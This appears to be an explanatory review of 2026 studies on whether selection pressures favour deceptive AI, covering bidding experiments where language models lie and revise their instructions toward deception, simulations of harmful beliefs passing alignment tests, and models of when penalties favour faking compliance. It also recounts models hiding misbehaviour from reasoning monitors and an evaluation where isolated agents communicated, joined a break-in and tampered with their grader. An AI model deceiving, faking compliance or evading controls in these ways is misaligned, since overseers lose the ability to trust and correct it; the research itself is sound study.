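*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in 50 invented business deals to see whether deception helps them win. In each deal, two agents compete for a client's contract. Each agent has a private profile of its abilities, costs and timelines, and its only goal is to win. GPT-4o plays the client and sees only what the bidders say. A second copy of GPT-4o, which takes no part in the deal, sees everything and counts the false claims.

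In the version with self-revision, an agent reads the record of a bidding session, reflects on why it won or lost, and rewrites its own instructions. When the rules permitted deception, Qwen3-Max raised its win rate from 12% to 56% this way and made more false claims. GPT-5's win rate reached 46%. Ying and colleagues report that agents also drifted towards deception when nobody steered their reflections, that deceptive strategies carried over to unfamiliar tasks better than honest ones, and that some agents justified or denied their lies.

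But the models lied often from the start. In single-round bidding, when the rules didn't mention deception, each of the six made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions. More lying didn't reliably help, either. In seven pairings of models that bid over several rounds, explicit permission to deceive never raised the reported win rate and usually lowered it.

The study calls deception an "evolutionarily stable strategy", which in biology means that a rare alternative can't spread through a population that uses it. The experiment couldn't show this, because each agent revised its instructions only once and no agent left more descendants than another. Boudry's standard for a Darwinian explanation is suitable here. Deceptive agents must outcompete honest ones over many generations because they inherit a deceptiveness that helps them reproduce. Revising instructions after a loss is learning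 in the inner loop. It would become part of an evolutionary process if people copied the winners' instructions into new agents, and the results suggest that those copies would inherit effective lies.

### Harmful beliefs that pass the test

*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) covers many generations, but it uses simple mathematical objects instead of language models. Each simulated model has a set of beliefs. Each belief has one number for how good it looks on an alignment test and another for how much good it does in the world. Models with better test results have more offspring, and the second number has no effect on reproduction. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it looks good but does harm, whether or not anything intends to deceive.

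The result depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between the two numbers. In the simplest version, the expected share of deceptive beliefs before selection is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π

Before selection, the share of deceptive beliefs is 25% when the test reveals nothing about real value, about 10% when ρ is 0.8, and zero when ρ is 1. With an uninformative test, selection raised the share from 25% to an average of 34.7% over 50 runs, because it removes beliefs that look bad, and half of the ones that look good are harmful. With a perfect test, no deceptive beliefs remained. Selecting more aggressively on the same test made the population settle sooner but hardly changed the final share, which was between 19% and 21.4% at every strength of selection.

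Another version draws beliefs from a beneficial, a neutral and a deceptive cluster. When the deceptive cluster supplied 10% of beliefs at the start, 31.8% of the final beliefs were deceptive. Selection probably didn't cause all of this increase. The neutral cluster's average real value is only 0.1, so some of its beliefs also look good but do harm, and the final count includes them. When each cluster supplied about a third of the beliefs, the average real value of the final models was roughly zero.

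Later versions add mutation and let the tests change. Eicher found that deception fell significantly, without a loss in test scores, only when evaluators both got better at recognizing real value and updated their questions while the models mutated. This supports changing tests over time but doesn't show how quickly real evaluators would have to improve.

### When selection rewards good conduct

Selection can favour good behaviour if that behaviour helps a lineage to reproduce. Two mathematical drafts from November 2026 work out when it does.

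*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) considers an agent that must choose between finishing its task and following a rule of conduct. All copies in a generation face the same conditions. In 80% of generations, only copies that chose the task reproduce, and in the other 20%, only copies that followed the rule do. A lineage that always chooses the task therefore dies out the first time reproduction requires following the rule.

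Suppose every successful copy leaves two offspring. A lineage that splits its copies evenly between the two actions halves and then doubles each generation, so it stays the same size. If 80% of copies choose the task and 20% choose the rule, the lineage grows by about 21% per generation, the highest possible long-run rate. Each copy in this mixture succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 80% for a copy that always chooses the task, but the mixture protects the lineage from extinction.

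The best policy therefore chooses each action with the same frequency that the environment rewards it, so it never breaks a rule that people never reward breaking. An agent that weighs the two objectives by a fixed formula can't always do this, because if the formula gives the task any positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even where people never reward breaking it. An agent that keeps count of what its environment rewards will eventually learn the right frequencies. Brennan and colleagues call this learning socialization when people supply the rewards.

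Later training can undo learned conduct. Suppose an agent has seen its environment reward the task 10 times and conduct 90 times in some situation, so it breaks the rule by choosing the task 10% of the time. If it then trains where only the task earns rewards, it takes 80 more rewards to reach an even split, or 800 if the agent started with ten times as much experience of people. But after only 20 of those rewards, the less experienced agent already breaks the rule 25% of the time. An agent that remembers only its last 100 rewards reaches an even split after about 45.

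A hard prohibition avoids this erosion, but it can't adapt if the rule turns out to be wrong. Brennan and colleagues think a prohibition is more suitable where one violation could end a deployment. In their experiments with small neural networks, memory and training targets also affected how socialization developed, but the researchers don't claim that deployed language models work the same way. The model also allows for people rewarding the wrong things, so a badly designed environment would teach bad conduct just as effectively.

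Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, ask whether AI's dependence on people could cause selection to favour systems that help them. In their model, an aligned copy spends some of its resources on serving people, while a self-directed copy spends everything on reproduction. Every AI lineage benefits from a healthier human population, including those that didn't help, so this shared benefit alone can't give aligned lineages an advantage. For selection to favour alignment, an aligned lineage has to receive something in return that its competitors don't.

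That return can come as rescue after a failure. Copies of one system share weights and infrastructure, so a single fault can disable most of them at once. If people mainly restore the systems that helped them, alignment works like insurance. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, assuming a fault in one generation in five. In normal generations, a self-directed copy leaves an average of 2 descendants and an aligned one leaves 1.5. After a fault, an aligned copy leaves 1, while a self-directed copy leaves 0.1 if people are good at telling the two apart and 0.8 if they aren't.

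| Share of copies that are aligned | Long-run growth factor, accurate rescue | Long-run growth factor, inaccurate rescue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 1.67 |
| 71% | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| All | 1.38 | 1.38 |

When rescue is accurate, a lineage does best with about 71% of its copies aligned, but it does best with none aligned if rescue is inaccurate or self-directed systems learn to restore themselves. Lo and Zhao prove that, when rescue is the only help people give, selection favours no alignment if people's accuracy falls below one threshold or AI's ability to restore itself rises above another.

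Both conditions can fail over time. Lineages may put resources into restoring themselves, and the AI population may grow until there is too little human help for each system. People may also stop working to identify aligned systems, since everyone benefits from that work whether or not they do it. Even if selection still favours some alignment, that may not be enough for people to survive.

In this model, penalties must be strong enough to make open misconduct less rewarding than honesty, but very strong ones can favour systems that fake compliance. In another invented example, an honest system earns 7 and evaluators wrongly penalize it 10% of the time. A system that openly misbehaves earns 10 and is caught 80% of the time. A system that fakes compliance earns 6, after subtracting the effort of faking, and is caught 2% of the time. Honesty does best only when the penalty is between about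 4.3 and 12.5. Above that range, wrongful penalties reduce the honest system's earnings so much that the rarely caught faker does better. Even if penalties establish alignment, it erodes after they end unless something else rewards it.

### Are deployed systems already evolving?

Companies already copy, modify and discard AI systems, but none of these models or experiments measured whether harmful traits spread among deployed systems because they help those systems reproduce. Lo and Zhao cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues (2025) that supports one part of the concern. When training strongly penalized misbehaviour visible in a model's written reasoning, the model learned to hide the misbehaviour instead of stopping. The experiment involved training a single model, so it did not test competition between lineages.

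In a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of their activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Brennan and colleagues, who describe the case, caution that it doesn't establish how the agents acquired this behaviour. The incident is evidence that agents can escape controls, which uncontrolled evolution would require, but it doesn't show that agents that misbehaved left more descendants than those that refused.

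Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose checking directly whether a system could evolve. They would look for five properties:

- It can create new copies or instances without human help.
- Prompts, memories, code or other traits persist in those copies.
- Something changes these traits, such as fine-tuning, merging or self-modification.
- Rewards, benchmarks, sales or success at evasion affect which variants continue.
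- It can act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services, robots or similar means.

The proposed rules would forbid systems from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and would require that people be able to revoke every variant. Developers of powerful agents would also have to keep records of each agent's ancestry, covering prompts, memories, tools, model merges and reward models. Researchers could combine these records with tests for deception to find out whether deceptive variants leave more descendants than honest ones. Neither side of the PNAS dispute has that evidence.
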